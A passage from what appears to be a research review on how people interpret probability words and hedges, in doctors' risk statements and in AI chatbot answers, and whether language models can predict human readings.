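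Base rates strongly affected how people read neutral terms such as "possible" and higher ones such as "usually", but had much less effect on low terms such as "rarely". In the second experiment, readings looked like some kind of average of the word's meaning and the base rate. Suppose that "possible" on its own means 50% to both Ruth and Daniel, but Ruth thinks 2% of these operations lead to serious complications and Daniel thinks 20% do. If they give the word and the base rate equal weight, they will read "serious complications are possible" as 26% and 35%. This 9-point reader spread is half the difference between their base rates, and it arises even though they understand the word identically.

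The surgeon's "uncommon" is a term for a low probability, so it should leave less room for this, though even a shift from 1% to 3% would triple the risk Daniel has in mind.

Base rates can affect people's impressions of a risk even when the statement includes a number. *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* (Patt and Schrag, 2003) describes an experiment by Windschitl and Weber in which people read that a traveller had a 30% chance of catching mild malaria. Those who thought the trip was to Calcutta tended to choose phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", while those who thought it was to Honolulu chose phrases such as "quite unlikely". The Calcutta group also later recalled higher numbers. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber argue that associations, such as the stronger one between malaria and Calcutta, can cause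 such effects separately from what people believe about base rates.

### Severe and mild harms

People could read "a slight chance" as a higher probability for a severe harm because the harm frightens them, or as a lower one because severe harms tend to be rarer. In *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words* (1990), Weber and Hilton found evidence of both. As Patt and Schrag recount, people estimated what probability a doctor meant by the same phrase when discussing warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. At first they gave lower estimates for the more serious conditions. After learning that the conditions were equally common, they gave higher estimates as severity increased, until the conditions became life-threatening and their estimates fell. Weber and Hilton also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rates explained.

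Most people who read about a side effect don't know its base rate, so in practice we might expect them to take the same word to mean a lower probability when the harm is severe. The pooled results in the health review modestly support this. "Rare" averaged 10% for severe events and 14% for mild ones, and "common" averaged 43% and 50%. Each average comes from just three studies, and the difference for "rare" could easily be due to chance.

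Patt and Schrag suggest that people also give lower readings because they expect warnings to be exaggerated. They gave 152 science students one of four questionnaires about the weather in Boston. Students playing a television forecaster described a 10% chance in words and tended to choose stronger words for a hurricane than for snow flurries. Students playing viewers saw the forecast "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Their most common reading was 1 to 10% for the hurricane and 10 to 33% for the snow. Patt and Schrag's interpretation is that forecasters exaggerate the chance of a disaster and viewers correct for it, so viewers still understand the intended probability. But the viewers may also have already thought that a hurricane was less likely than snow, and the experiment didn't separate the two explanations.

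### Softened bad news

A doctor giving bad news has the opposite incentive from a forecaster issuing a warning. In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) asked 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. Each person rated how well probabilities from 10 to 100% matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers took the peak of these ratings (the membership function) as the person's reading. The average reading was 59% for insomnia and 67% for deafness, although the two conditions were about equally common in France.

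The participants then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" out of uncertainty or tact. Only 17% chose tact for insomnia, compared with 60% for deafness. People who thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness put its chance at 74% on average, compared with 55% among those who thought the doctor was unsure. The 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions gave them almost the same chance, 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness.

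Politeness can therefore divide readers who understand "possibly" in the same way, because some take it literally and others think it politely hides worse news. But this explains little of how much readers differed. The standard deviation for deafness was 32 points overall, 34 among those who thought the doctor was unsure and 28 among those who thought the doctor was being tactful. The difference between the two groups accounts for less than a tenth of the variance.

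The order of the questions also leaves some doubt about cause and effect. People gave their numbers before they explained the doctor's motive, so someone who had given a high number may have chosen tact to justify it. The researchers also excluded 131 people who considered insomnia worse news than deafness, which probably made the effect look clearer than it would among patients in general.

The effect also appears outside medicine. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2005), in *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face*, gave 112 students neutral predictions as well as criticisms and demands, such as "You have possibly made a big mistake". The average peak for "possibly" was 58% in the neutral predictions and 70% in the criticisms and demands. For "probably", it was 67% and 80%.

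Readers who suspect a speaker of being tactful about a risk are sometimes right. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, had 132 people tell a friend about a 50% chance of bad news by picking a phrase from a list. In 41.6% of cases, people said they had been trying to be tactful or to protect themselves in case they were wrong. When the news was that a second-hand car might break down, 51% of the tactful speakers picked a phrase for a chance below 50%, compared with 14% of those who only wanted to inform. But some of the self-protective speakers picked a phrase for a chance above 50%, so a listener who always adjusts upwards will sometimes end up further from the true figure.

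Other experiments have found less sign of softening. Clelland and Haigh (2023), in *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, asked people to play a medical specialist and write a letter about a diagnosis, either to the patient or to the patient's family doctor. Letters to patients contained more expressions such as "unfortunately", but no more hedges such as "possibly". A second group rated the letters, and the writers' efforts at tact made no difference to the meaning these raters perceived. Clelland (2022), in *Understanding how pragmatic factors influence ambiguity*, found that people considered "a few people" a tactful way to introduce a severe side effect, but didn't take it to mean the side effect was more likely.

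These results can be reconciled. Sirota and Juanchich's speakers had to choose a probability phrase, so they could be tactful only by changing the probability, whereas the letter writers could apologise instead. The statements also differ, since "you will possibly go deaf" predicts what will happen to the listener, while "a few people suffer deafness" describes patients in general. "Serious complications are uncommon" is closer to the second, so suspicions of tact may affect it less than they affect "possibly". If so, the greater worry is that a patient will take an honest "possibly" as tact and assume the worst.

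### Risks stated by a chatbot

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which several people gave probabilities for the same risk stated by a chatbot, so we don't know how much readers' estimates differ. In one of the closest studies, *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, 328 patients at hospitals in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon rated answers about radiation risks without knowing who had written them. They found ChatGPT's answers more satisfying, trustworthy and reassuring than those from official institutions. These ratings don't measure how large patients thought the risks were, and two patients could find the same answer reassuring even if one took it to mean a 1% risk and the other a risk of one in a million.

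*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) studied warnings about health chatbots, not risks that chatbots describe. The warnings lowered people's trust without making them more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Some people also drew unintended conclusions. One took an example about privacy to mean that an AI could retrieve a real person's medical records. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested how chatbots interpret "rare", "common" and "possible", so its results aren't direct evidence about human readers. The next section covers an experiment with medical answers from a simulated AI search engine.

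The findings on side-effect terms probably apply to chatbots too, since words like "rare" are the same whoever writes them. The findings on politeness may not, because they depend on what readers think the speaker is trying to do. Someone who assumes a chatbot has no reason to spare their feelings might take its "possibly" literally, while someone who finds chatbots eager to please might suspect it of softening the answer even more than a doctor would.

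## How people read hedges in AI answers

The reply about ibuprofen contains both "I think" and "will likely", so Ruth must weigh two hedges before she reaches the risk of bleeding. A real AI answer gives her other cues too, including the length of the explanation, its tone and any hedges in earlier replies. Most experiments on such answers compare the averages of groups who saw different wording. This shows how much a hedge changes people's readings on average, but not how much readers of the same hedge differ. One large project collected several ratings of every sentence, but the researchers removed most of the disagreement.

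### Ten thousand hedged sentences

In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) wanted a quick way to turn a hedged sentence into a confidence score. They asked each of four language models (GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to state the known answers to 200 factual questions in 50 ways per answer, ten for each of five levels of confidence. They then drew 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences at random.

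Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, then rated how confident each sentence sounded, from 0 to 100. Each survey contained 100 of the sentences and five check sentences that PhD students had already rated. The researchers rejected a survey if at least three check ratings were more than two standard deviations from the students' average. About 90% of surveys passed. Five people rated each sentence, which gave 50,000 ratings.

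Some workers who passed the check still ignored the instructions. For example, they were supposed to give 0 to any reply that declined to answer, but some gave 100. Tao and colleagues identified the workers who consistently gave 0 to such replies, and used their ratings to calculate a mean and standard deviation for each confidence level. From all the ratings, they then kept only those within one standard deviation of the mean for their level, which left 12,762, or about a quarter. Finally, they kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings and treated each sentence's average rating as its correct score.

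| Confidence level requested | Example of wording | Sentences kept |
|---|---|---|
| High | "He was precisely 20" | 64 |
| Moderate | "If I recall correctly" | 988 |
| Low | "I'd guess that" | 428 |
| Lowest | "Maybe" | 131 |
| Complete uncertainty | "I don't have that information" | 11 |

A random draw should have included about 2,000 sentences from each level. About half of the moderate sentences passed the filter, but only one in 30 of the most confident sentences and one in 180 of the refusals did. This is odd, because people usually agree most about words near the ends of the scale. The filter may have caused this. If the careful workers agreed closely about refusals and confident sentences, the standard deviation for those levels would have been small, and a rating only a few points away would have fallen outside the limits.

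### What the filter did to the disagreement

Suppose the limits for moderate sentences were 40 and 70, and five people rated one such sentence 20, 45, 55, 65 and 95. The filter would remove the 20 and the 95. The average would only fall from 56 to 55, but the standard deviation would fall from 27 points to 10. However much people disagreed about the sentence, no two of the remaining ratings could be more than 30 points apart. Even if every rating were sincere and the ratings followed a bell curve, removing those more than one standard deviation from the mean would cut the standard deviation almost in half.

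The rule about three surviving ratings then removes many of the sentences that divide people most. With the same limits, a sentence rated 10, 20, 50, 80 and 90 would keep only one rating and be removed. Any estimate of reader spread from the 1,622 sentences will therefore be too low. The rule can also remove sentences that people agree about. If a model wrote a sentence to express low confidence and all five readers rated it between 80 and 90, the sentence would probably be removed because the ratings didn't match the intended confidence.

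The paper prints all five ratings for six of its benchmark sentences, and the highest and lowest ratings of each sentence differ by only 10 to 20 points. These six are unusual, because few sentences in the benchmark kept more than three ratings. One of them, "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021", contains two hedges and averages 55. The survey instructions had given 30 as the score for a similar sentence whose only hedge was "It might have been". These readers evidently didn't multiply one doubt by the other, which Kent feared readers of "we believe it likely" might do. But this is a single sentence, and the filter may have removed lower ratings of others like it.

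The 50,000 unfiltered ratings probably err in the other direction, since careless answers would exaggerate the differences between readers. If the careful workers had been typical and their ratings had followed a bell curve, about 68% of all ratings would have passed the filter, but only 26% did. A slider moved at random would land within a given 25-point range about a quarter of the time. Either many workers were careless or people hear very different degrees of confidence in the same sentence, and we can't tell which from these totals.

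Even a worker who rated a refusal 100 may have read it closely. In "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that", the speaker expresses no confidence in any answer but sounds quite sure that they can't give one. An earlier scoring method by Yona and others, which Tao and colleagues compare with their own, gives refusals the maximum score. The rating of 100 was still a mistake here, because the workers had clear instructions to give refusals 0.

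Filtering made sense for Tao and colleagues because they needed one score per sentence to test programs against, and random ratings would have pulled the averages towards the middle of the scale. The program they trained on human ratings had a typical error of about 7 points against these scores. They acknowledge that using the average as the truth is "suboptimal", because people perceive hedges so differently. Their example is "I believe the answer is apple", which one person could reasonably rate 30% and another 70%. They suggest that future programs predict a distribution of ratings for each sentence.

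However, their instructions gave 60 as the score for a sentence with "I believe". This told workers who would otherwise have said 30 or 70 what answer was expected, so the survey reduced disagreement before anyone filtered the results.

Researchers could still learn a good deal from the original ratings about how readers differ. Each survey contains 100 ratings by one person, covering sentences at many levels of confidence. A worker who clicked at random would produce ratings unrelated to the wording, while an attentive worker who gave low ratings throughout would still rate "definitely" above "maybe". Researchers could remove the random clickers, keep the attentive low raters, and estimate how much of the remaining variation comes from readers. They could also report how far the PhD students differed on the check sentences. Tao and colleagues must have calculated this to set the two-standard-deviation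 rule, but the paper doesn't give the figures.

### Sounding confident and seeming right

Tao's workers rated how confident a sentence sounded, but someone with a sore back wants to know how likely the tablets are to help. A hedge can affect these two judgements very differently. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) reported an experiment in which 210 people in the UK judged recorded exchanges from a puzzle game. In each exchange, a player described a puzzle piece, and an AI (GPT-4.1) picked one of 24 similar pieces. The player couldn't see which one.

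Participants took the role of the player. They rated from 0 to 100 how confident the AI sounded and how likely it was to have picked the right piece, then chose whether to accept the move or challenge it. The AI had been right only 36% of the time. One group of about 42 people read the AI's original messages, and a second group also got a precise description of the piece. A third group got the messages and the description, plus hedges that the researchers had added for about half of the wrong moves.

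For a fourth group, the researchers placed the hedges without using the correct answers. They had asked the AI for a probability for each of the 24 pieces, and added a hedge when the entropy of these probabilities was high. The fifth group read the original messages but could see the board.

| What the group saw | How confident the AI sounded | How likely it was to be right | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
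|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 85.5 | 77.6 | 79% | 78% |
| Descriptions | 85.7 | 67.3 | 79% | 57% |
| Descriptions, with hedges on wrong moves | 58.5 | 56.1 | 74% | 36% |
| Descriptions, with hedges based on the AI's probabilities | 56.6 | 61.5 | 60% | 50% |
| Original messages and the board | 83.3 | 53.7 | 65% | 30% |

Descriptions made people more doubtful about the moves without making the AI sound any less confident, presumably because people could see that some pieces didn't match what the player had asked for. Hedges changed how confident the AI sounded more than they changed what people believed. On the wrong moves where the third group saw a hedge, the rating for how confident the AI sounded was 50 points lower than in the group with descriptions alone, but the rating for how likely the move was to be right was only 17 points lower. A survey that asks how confident a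 sentence sounds could therefore be a very misleading guide to what people will believe after reading it.

The two groups with hedges thought the AI sounded about equally unsure overall, but the hedges were less useful when they depended on the AI's own probabilities. Those hedges appeared on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. People who saw them accepted the 13 right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% for people who saw only the descriptions. People understood the hedges well enough, but the AI's probabilities did not predict its mistakes well.

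Poelitz and colleagues averaged each person's ratings before comparing the groups, so they don't report how much people differed in rating the same message. The data could show this for both questions wherever several people in a group rated the same move. It would be useful to know which question people disagree about more, since they might agree that "I'm not sure" sounds unsure but disagree about how much it should lower their opinion of the answer.

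### "I'm not sure, but..." in medical answers

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied whether hedges affect how much people rely on an AI's answers. The researchers asked 404 people to answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any sources they liked. Of the participants, 290 also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers adapted these answers from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

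One group saw the answers without hedges. A second group saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", at the start of half the answers. A third group saw an impersonal hedge instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

People agreed with the AI 80.9% of the time when they saw no hedges, 77.6% with the impersonal hedges and 74.8% with the first-person ones. Their average confidence in its answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.95, 3.80 and 3.66 respectively. Only the first-person hedges produced a statistically significant difference from no hedges. They also raised people's accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, close to the 74.2% accuracy of people who had no AI to consult. The hedges were placed at random, but they could still help because this AI was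 wrong half the time. Almost anything that made people more cautious would have improved their answers. With a more accurate AI, the same caution could have made their answers worse.

These are group averages, but Kim and colleagues also report some differences between individuals. About one in ten people in the groups shown hedges did not report noticing any uncertainty, although the AI had expressed it in four answers. These people may have skipped the hedges, which would make their readings differ from other people's even if everyone understood the words in the same way.

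People also disagreed about why the AI was unsure. Of the 186 people who saw hedges, 102 thought it had been unable to answer that question, perhaps because its sources conflicted, and ten thought the question was inherently hard. Five took the hedge as encouragement to check. A few suspected that the AI was avoiding blame, trying to appear more human or following a rule about medical advice. Someone who thinks the AI found conflicting evidence has good reason to lower their estimate, unlike someone who sees the hedge as a routine disclaimer. The wording influenced these explanations. Among people who saw first-person hedges, 20.7% blamed the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of those who saw impersonal ones.

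Averages can hide differences between readers. In the group with impersonal hedges, people clicked on the AI's sources for 33.0% of hedged answers and 32.4% of the others, so on average the hedges seem to have made no difference. But 50 of the 94 people never clicked on a source, 17 clicked on at least one for every question, and only 27 clicked for some questions and not others. People differed so much that the researchers' planned statistical model didn't fit properly.

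Researchers could use the same data to measure how much readers' confidence ratings for the same answer differed, and whether they differed more for hedged answers than for plain ones. In each group with hedges, about 46 people should have seen the hedged version of any one answer, and each of them rated their confidence in it. The scale had only five steps, with labels such as "fairly confident" that are open to interpretation, so the ratings wouldn't convert neatly into percentages.

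Researchers could test whether a hedge affects most people slightly or a few people a lot. In the first-person group, average confidence was 3.88 for plain answers and 3.44 for hedged ones. That 0.44 drop could mean that 44% of ratings fell by one step, or that 22% fell by two. If the same few people accounted for most of the drop, a developer would learn more from studying them than from the average.

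### Hedges in earlier answers

A hedge can also change how people read answers that don't contain one. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in Kim's first-person group gave the correct answer 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw hedges. Having read "I'm not sure" several times, they may have become wary of everything the AI told them. Impersonal hedges had no such effect, and people in that group gave the correct answer 32.8% of the time.

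The puzzle experiment gave a similar result. People who saw hedges on wrong moves gave the AI's unhedged right moves an average confidence rating of 78, compared with 89 from people who saw only descriptions. For unhedged wrong moves, the averages were 70 and 85.

But a missing hedge may sometimes reassure people. The group whose hedges depended on the AI's probabilities accepted 62% of the wrong moves that had no hedge, slightly more than the 56% accepted by people who saw only descriptions. People in the first group may have assumed that the AI would have expressed doubt if it had any. These comparisons were not the main aim of either experiment, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

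If such effects are real, a study of how differently people read an answer has to give everyone the same conversation, because two people who see the same sentence after different exchanges may read it differently. Results like Tao's, which come from isolated sentences, may also change once people have seen how often a chatbot hedges.

### Longer explanations and confident tone

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in AI answers, even when the extra length doesn't make the answers more accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found this when they compared people's confidence in AI answers with the models' own confidence, a difference they call the *calibration gap*. They also measured the *discrimination gap*, the difference between how well people and models can tell correct answers from incorrect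 ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's confidence.

The calibration gap is much like reading bias, but it compares readers' confidence with the model's confidence instead of comparing their readings with an intended meaning. Like reading bias, it can be zero even when readers disagree widely. Readers' confidence can reflect what they already know about the subject as well as how they read the answer.

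These averages don't show whether length impresses everyone or only some people. One reader may take a long explanation as a sign of knowledge, while another skims it and a third finds a mistake in it. Steyvers and colleagues needed individual confidence ratings to calculate the gaps. If several people rated both the short and long versions of the same answer, those ratings could show whether length reduces or increases the differences between readers.

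A confident tone can make people less likely to notice a mistake. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people an AI's explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short scenario. The researchers deliberately put errors into many of the explanations and varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "without doubt" in others. People detected 50.4% of errors in hedged explanations, 47.0% in the original wording and 40.5% in confident explanations. Their average reported trust in the AI barely changed with tone, ranging from 2.56 to 2.70 on a seven-point scale.

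Readers who noticed an error trusted the AI much less than those who missed one, with average ratings of 1.99 and 3.12. This suggests that two people may disagree about an answer because one of them spotted an error the other missed. The distrust could also have come first, since people who distrust AI may look harder for mistakes.

Unlike the other experiments, this one can't show how much readers of the same text differ, even with the full data. Each of the 800 people read one explanation, and there were 800 explanations. Each explanation therefore had about one reader, so nobody can separate differences between readers from differences between texts. Showing each person only one explanation was sensible, because reading one could have affected how they read the next.

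### The same readers in two languages

The same person may react differently to AI hedges in different languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 135 people who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese, with 45 in each group. Each person saw 60 hard geography questions, half in each of their two languages, with the opening of an AI's reply, such as "It is most likely". They chose whether to use the AI's answer or look up the answer themselves.

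When the opening expressed strong certainty, people relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers relied on it more in Japanese than in English for every type of phrase, including the weak ones. The researchers link this to hedging being more common in Japanese, so people may treat "I think" as a normal way to end a sentence and pay less attention to the doubt. Because the same people answered in both languages, Japanese speakers being more trusting in general can't explain the difference.

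Rathi and colleagues estimated the practical risk by multiplying these reliance rates by how often a model was wrong when it expressed strong certainty. The result for GPT-4o was about 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. These figures are rough because the error rates came from multiple-choice exam questions and the reliance rates came from geography trivia, and people may well rely on an AI more for one than for the other.

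The reliance rates are group averages, and very different patterns of individual behavior could produce the same 66% rate. If everyone had a 66% chance of relying on each strong phrase, about one person in eight would rely on all five strong phrases they saw in English. If two thirds of people always relied on strong phrases and the rest never did, two people in three would rely on all five. Researchers could compare individual choices with these two patterns to see which is closer. Five choices are too few to describe any one person precisely, but across 135 people they are enough to distinguish these extremes.

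The paper does report disagreement in an earlier stage, when three people per language sorted the models' phrases into weak, moderate and strong certainty. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. People disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong and tended to agree about weak ones. Rathi and colleagues suspect that agreement was lowest in Mandarin partly because the models produced few weak phrases there. Like the reliability coefficient, kappa depends on which phrases are in the set.

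The researchers first tested 15 people per language on 15 phrases, kept the six whose ratings best matched the researchers' own, and chose three of those. They also left out the roughly 5% of phrases on which the three had no majority. Even after this selection, agreement was only fair to moderate, and a random group would probably have agreed even less.

Some of the differences between languages may therefore come from how the phrases were sorted. "It is likely" was grouped with the moderate phrases in English, but its German equivalent, "Es ist wahrscheinlich", was grouped with the weak ones, so comparing reliance on weak phrases in the two languages isn't the same as comparing reliance on a phrase and its translation.

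### What readers already think of AI

A reader's general opinion of AI could affect how they read every hedge. Park and colleagues cite research in which people's attitudes to AI predicted their ability to detect errors better than their demographics did. In that research, people with more favourable attitudes also tended to rely on AI too much. An enthusiast and a sceptic might both hear doubt in "I'm not sure, but it seems", but the enthusiast might still think the answer is probably right.

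The medical and puzzle experiments both collected information that could test this. In the medical experiment, Kim's participants rated how they felt about language models, how familiar they were with them and how often they used them. Their ratings varied a good deal, with standard deviations of about 1 point on five-point scales, but the main analysis compared only the groups. In the puzzle experiment, Poelitz and colleagues asked people how much they trusted AI models and how well they thought they could detect an AI's uncertainty, then used the answers to check that the groups were similar.

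With either dataset, researchers could compare how trusting and sceptical people rated the same hedged message. The puzzle data would be especially useful because people rated both how confident the AI sounded and whether it was right. If trusting and sceptical readers agreed on how confident the AI sounded but not on whether it was right, clearer hedges would do little to reduce their disagreement, because both groups would already be hearing the same amount of doubt. However, people completed the puzzle questionnaire after giving their ratings, so the AI's performance in the game may have influenced how much they said they trusted AI.

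## Whether language models can stand in for human readers

Measuring how much readers differ requires many people to read each text, which can get expensive. Belem and colleagues paid each participant $2 for 28 readings, or about 7 cents a reading. At that rate, a hundred readings of each of Tao's 10,000 hedged sentences would cost about $71,000. A developer would have to pay again each time a chatbot's wording changed. Some researchers therefore use language models to predict how a text will come across, because a model can rate thousands of sentences quickly and cheaply.

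### What a substitute has to get right

How closely a language model must match human readers depends on what is being measured. Measuring reading bias only requires the model to reproduce the average human reading. If people take "likely" to mean 75% on average, a model that answers 75% every time is good enough. But it would be useless for measuring reader spread, because its answers would show no disagreement between readers.

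A model could also match the average and spread of people's readings of "possible" but miss that those readings form two groups, one near 0% and the other near 50%. The shape of the distribution determines how many readers fall on each side of a threshold, such as the 40% chance of rain at which someone would move a picnic indoors.

Early results on average readings were encouraging. Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, compared the numbers that people and GPT-4 gave to 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. By Belem's account, GPT-4's numbers differed from people's about as much as people's numbers differed from one another, or less. But this test is quite easy to pass, because a model that always gives the average will seem closer to people than they are to each other. If readings follow a bell curve with a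 standard deviation of 15 points, two people's readings differ by 17 points on average, while one person's reading is on average only 12 points from the mean.

### Ninety-four people and ten models

Belem and colleagues gave ten models the same task as their 94 human participants, which was to judge what speakers such as Maria believed. The researchers combined the 14 expressions with 60 claims that nobody could check. Between April and June 2024, they tested ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini and six open models.

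Their main score, Proportional Agreement, is the average of

*P*(*k* | *u*)

over all of a model's answers. Here *u* is the expression, *k* is the model's answer, and *P*(*k* | *u*) is the share of human answers to that expression that were also *k*. Suppose ten people read "likely", and two say 60, five say 70 and three say 80. A model that answers 70 scores 0.5, and one that answers 80 scores 0.3. A model that answers 75 scores 0, although it is only 5 points from the most common answer.

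Suppose a second model reproduces the panel's spread of answers exactly, answering 60 in 20% of cases, 70 in 50% and 80 in 30%. It scores 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.38, which is worse than the 0.5 for a model that says 70 every time. A model therefore scores higher by always giving the most popular answer than by varying as much as people do.

In the experiment, someone who always gave the most popular answer would have scored 27.6%, and individual people averaged 17.6%. Eight of the ten models scored above the human average, seven of them by a statistically significant margin, and Gemini scored highest, at 25.4%. These results show that most of the models could produce the conventional reading of each expression, but not that they could replace a panel of people. A score well above 17.6% is a sign that a model's answers are too uniform.

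The table compares several models' scores with two other measures. The gap between averages is the typical distance between a model's average for an expression and the panel's. The interquartile range, which measures spread, is averaged over the expressions. The *temperature* setting controls how random a model's output is. At 0 a model always gives its most probable answer, and at 1 it draws answers in proportion to their probabilities.

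| | Proportional Agreement | Gap between averages | Interquartile range, temperature 0 | Interquartile range, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 17.6% | 8.9 | 15.0 (whole panel) | – |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 4.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 23.6% | 5.6 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| ChatGPT | 19.7% | 6.8 | 4.6 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 5.6 | 3.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 17.8% | 12.0 | 15.4 | 21.5 |

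GPT-4's answers came within 5 points of the panel's averages but hardly varied. The small Llama model almost exactly matched the panel's interquartile range, but its averages were much less accurate. The match in spread was also something of a coincidence, because the variation had different sources. At temperature 0 a model gives one answer to each sentence, so Llama's answers varied because the claims changed, for example from Maria's boss's pets to someone's flight time. The panel's answers varied largely because 94 different people gave them.

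ChatGPT's results show that the main score, Proportional Agreement, can be misleading. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 1, the score fell from 19.7 to 16.4%, but ChatGPT's histograms moved closer to the human ones. The Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one histogram into the other, fell from 9.3 points to 7.7. A measure like Wasserstein distance is therefore better for choosing a model to imitate a panel.

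### When the model knows the facts

People in this experiment were fairly good at keeping what they knew out of their readings, while the models' readings depended more on whether the statement was true. Belem and colleagues made 30 true statements and 30 false ones from 30 easy trivia questions, and attributed them to speakers as before. All ten models' scores fell, by 4.3 percentage points on average, compared with 0.9 for people. The six best models' readings of the same expressions averaged 7 points lower when the statement was false, and the gap was as large as 49.5 points for "possible". The pattern held for all but one model on 400 further statements from school science questions.

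The problem can also affect what a model writes. In June 2024, the researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists believed something was "probable". The headline about human activity and climate change said that scientists "conclude" it, while the one about vaccines and autism said that a study "suggests" a "possible link". A reader of the second headline would not learn that the scientists in the passage thought the link was probable, though most of us would prefer that headline to a more confident one.

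A language model's knowledge of a subject could distort its predictions of how people will read an answer about it. This is a problem for testing real AI answers, which mostly concern facts that a model has some information about. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that a side effect is "rare", and the true rate is 0.05%. The patient may well take the word to mean 10%. A model that has learned the true rate might predict that patients will read it as close to 0.05%, so the wording would seem clear when it isn't. This error could become more serious as models learn more about medicine.

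### Nineteen models and "possible"

Newer models have the same strengths and some of the same weaknesses. In August 2026, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reported a test of 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model 11 probability expressions, with no speaker or claim attached, and asked it ten times to put a number on each. They compared the answers with the human averages that Mosteller and Youtz published in 1990.

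The models' averages ranked the words in the same order as people's did and were close to people's on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. The human figure averages the two camps, so a model's answer of 50 could match how people in the higher camp read the word. The models' answers don't include the lower camp's reading.

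The models also treated "likely" and "unlikely" more symmetrically than people did. If the two words were exact opposites, their averages would add up to 100. They add up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, who place "unlikely" further from the middle than "likely". A writer who relied on these models would therefore expect readers to take "unlikely" as a higher chance than they do.

The researchers then asked each model to explain its number in three or four sentences. This made most models' own answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. For "possible", however, several of the strongest models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave much more varied answers when they had to explain them. Perhaps writing out a reason brings up the literal meaning in some answers and the "barely possible" meaning in others. The researchers suggest something similar, but they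 had only ten answers per model, too few to test whether the distribution had two peaks.

Some of the other variation came from mistakes unrelated to the meaning of words, which look the same as disagreement in a table of results. When GPT-5.4 nano had to explain its number for "impossible", some answers were close to 0, others were 50, and at least one was 90 because the model had reversed the scale. GPT-OSS-20B gave "almost certain" a 1% chance after reasoning about how rarely a text with such odd quotation marks would occur.

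In a further test, the researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5's answers were 4.5 points from the original number on average. Four models missed by more than the 25 points you'd expect from answering 50 every time. All four were small models, which are the cheapest to run on thousands of sentences.

### "Likely" at 80%

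A study by three researchers at the University of Southern California, published in *npj Complexity*, gives less reason to expect models to match people's average readings. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama models and ERNIE-4.0 to assign probabilities to 17 phrases in dozens of scenarios. The models differed significantly from people on 13 of the phrases, according to the university's account (Ballon, *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*). People read "likely" as a probability of roughly two thirds, while GPT-4 often put it near four fifths. The models agreed well with people about phrases such as "almost certain", but gave overlapping ranges to "likely", "very likely" and "probably", which people tend to tell apart. GPT-3.5 was sometimes closer to people than GPT-4 was.

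These findings conflict less with Belem's than they seem to. A statistically significant difference can be small, and "13 out of 17" doesn't measure how far apart the averages were. The size of the gap also depends on which readers the model is compared with, so researchers need to specify them when they say how well a model imitates readers. "Likely" averaged 75% in the Dutch survey, and 73 or 75% in Wintle's, depending on the question. GPT-4's 80% is only 5 to 7 points above those figures, but about 13 points above two thirds.

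The flattened distinctions may be more of a problem in practice. Someone deciding between "likely" and "very likely" for a chatbot's reply wants to know whether the choice will matter to readers. If they rely on a model that gives both phrases nearly the same number, they would conclude that it won't.

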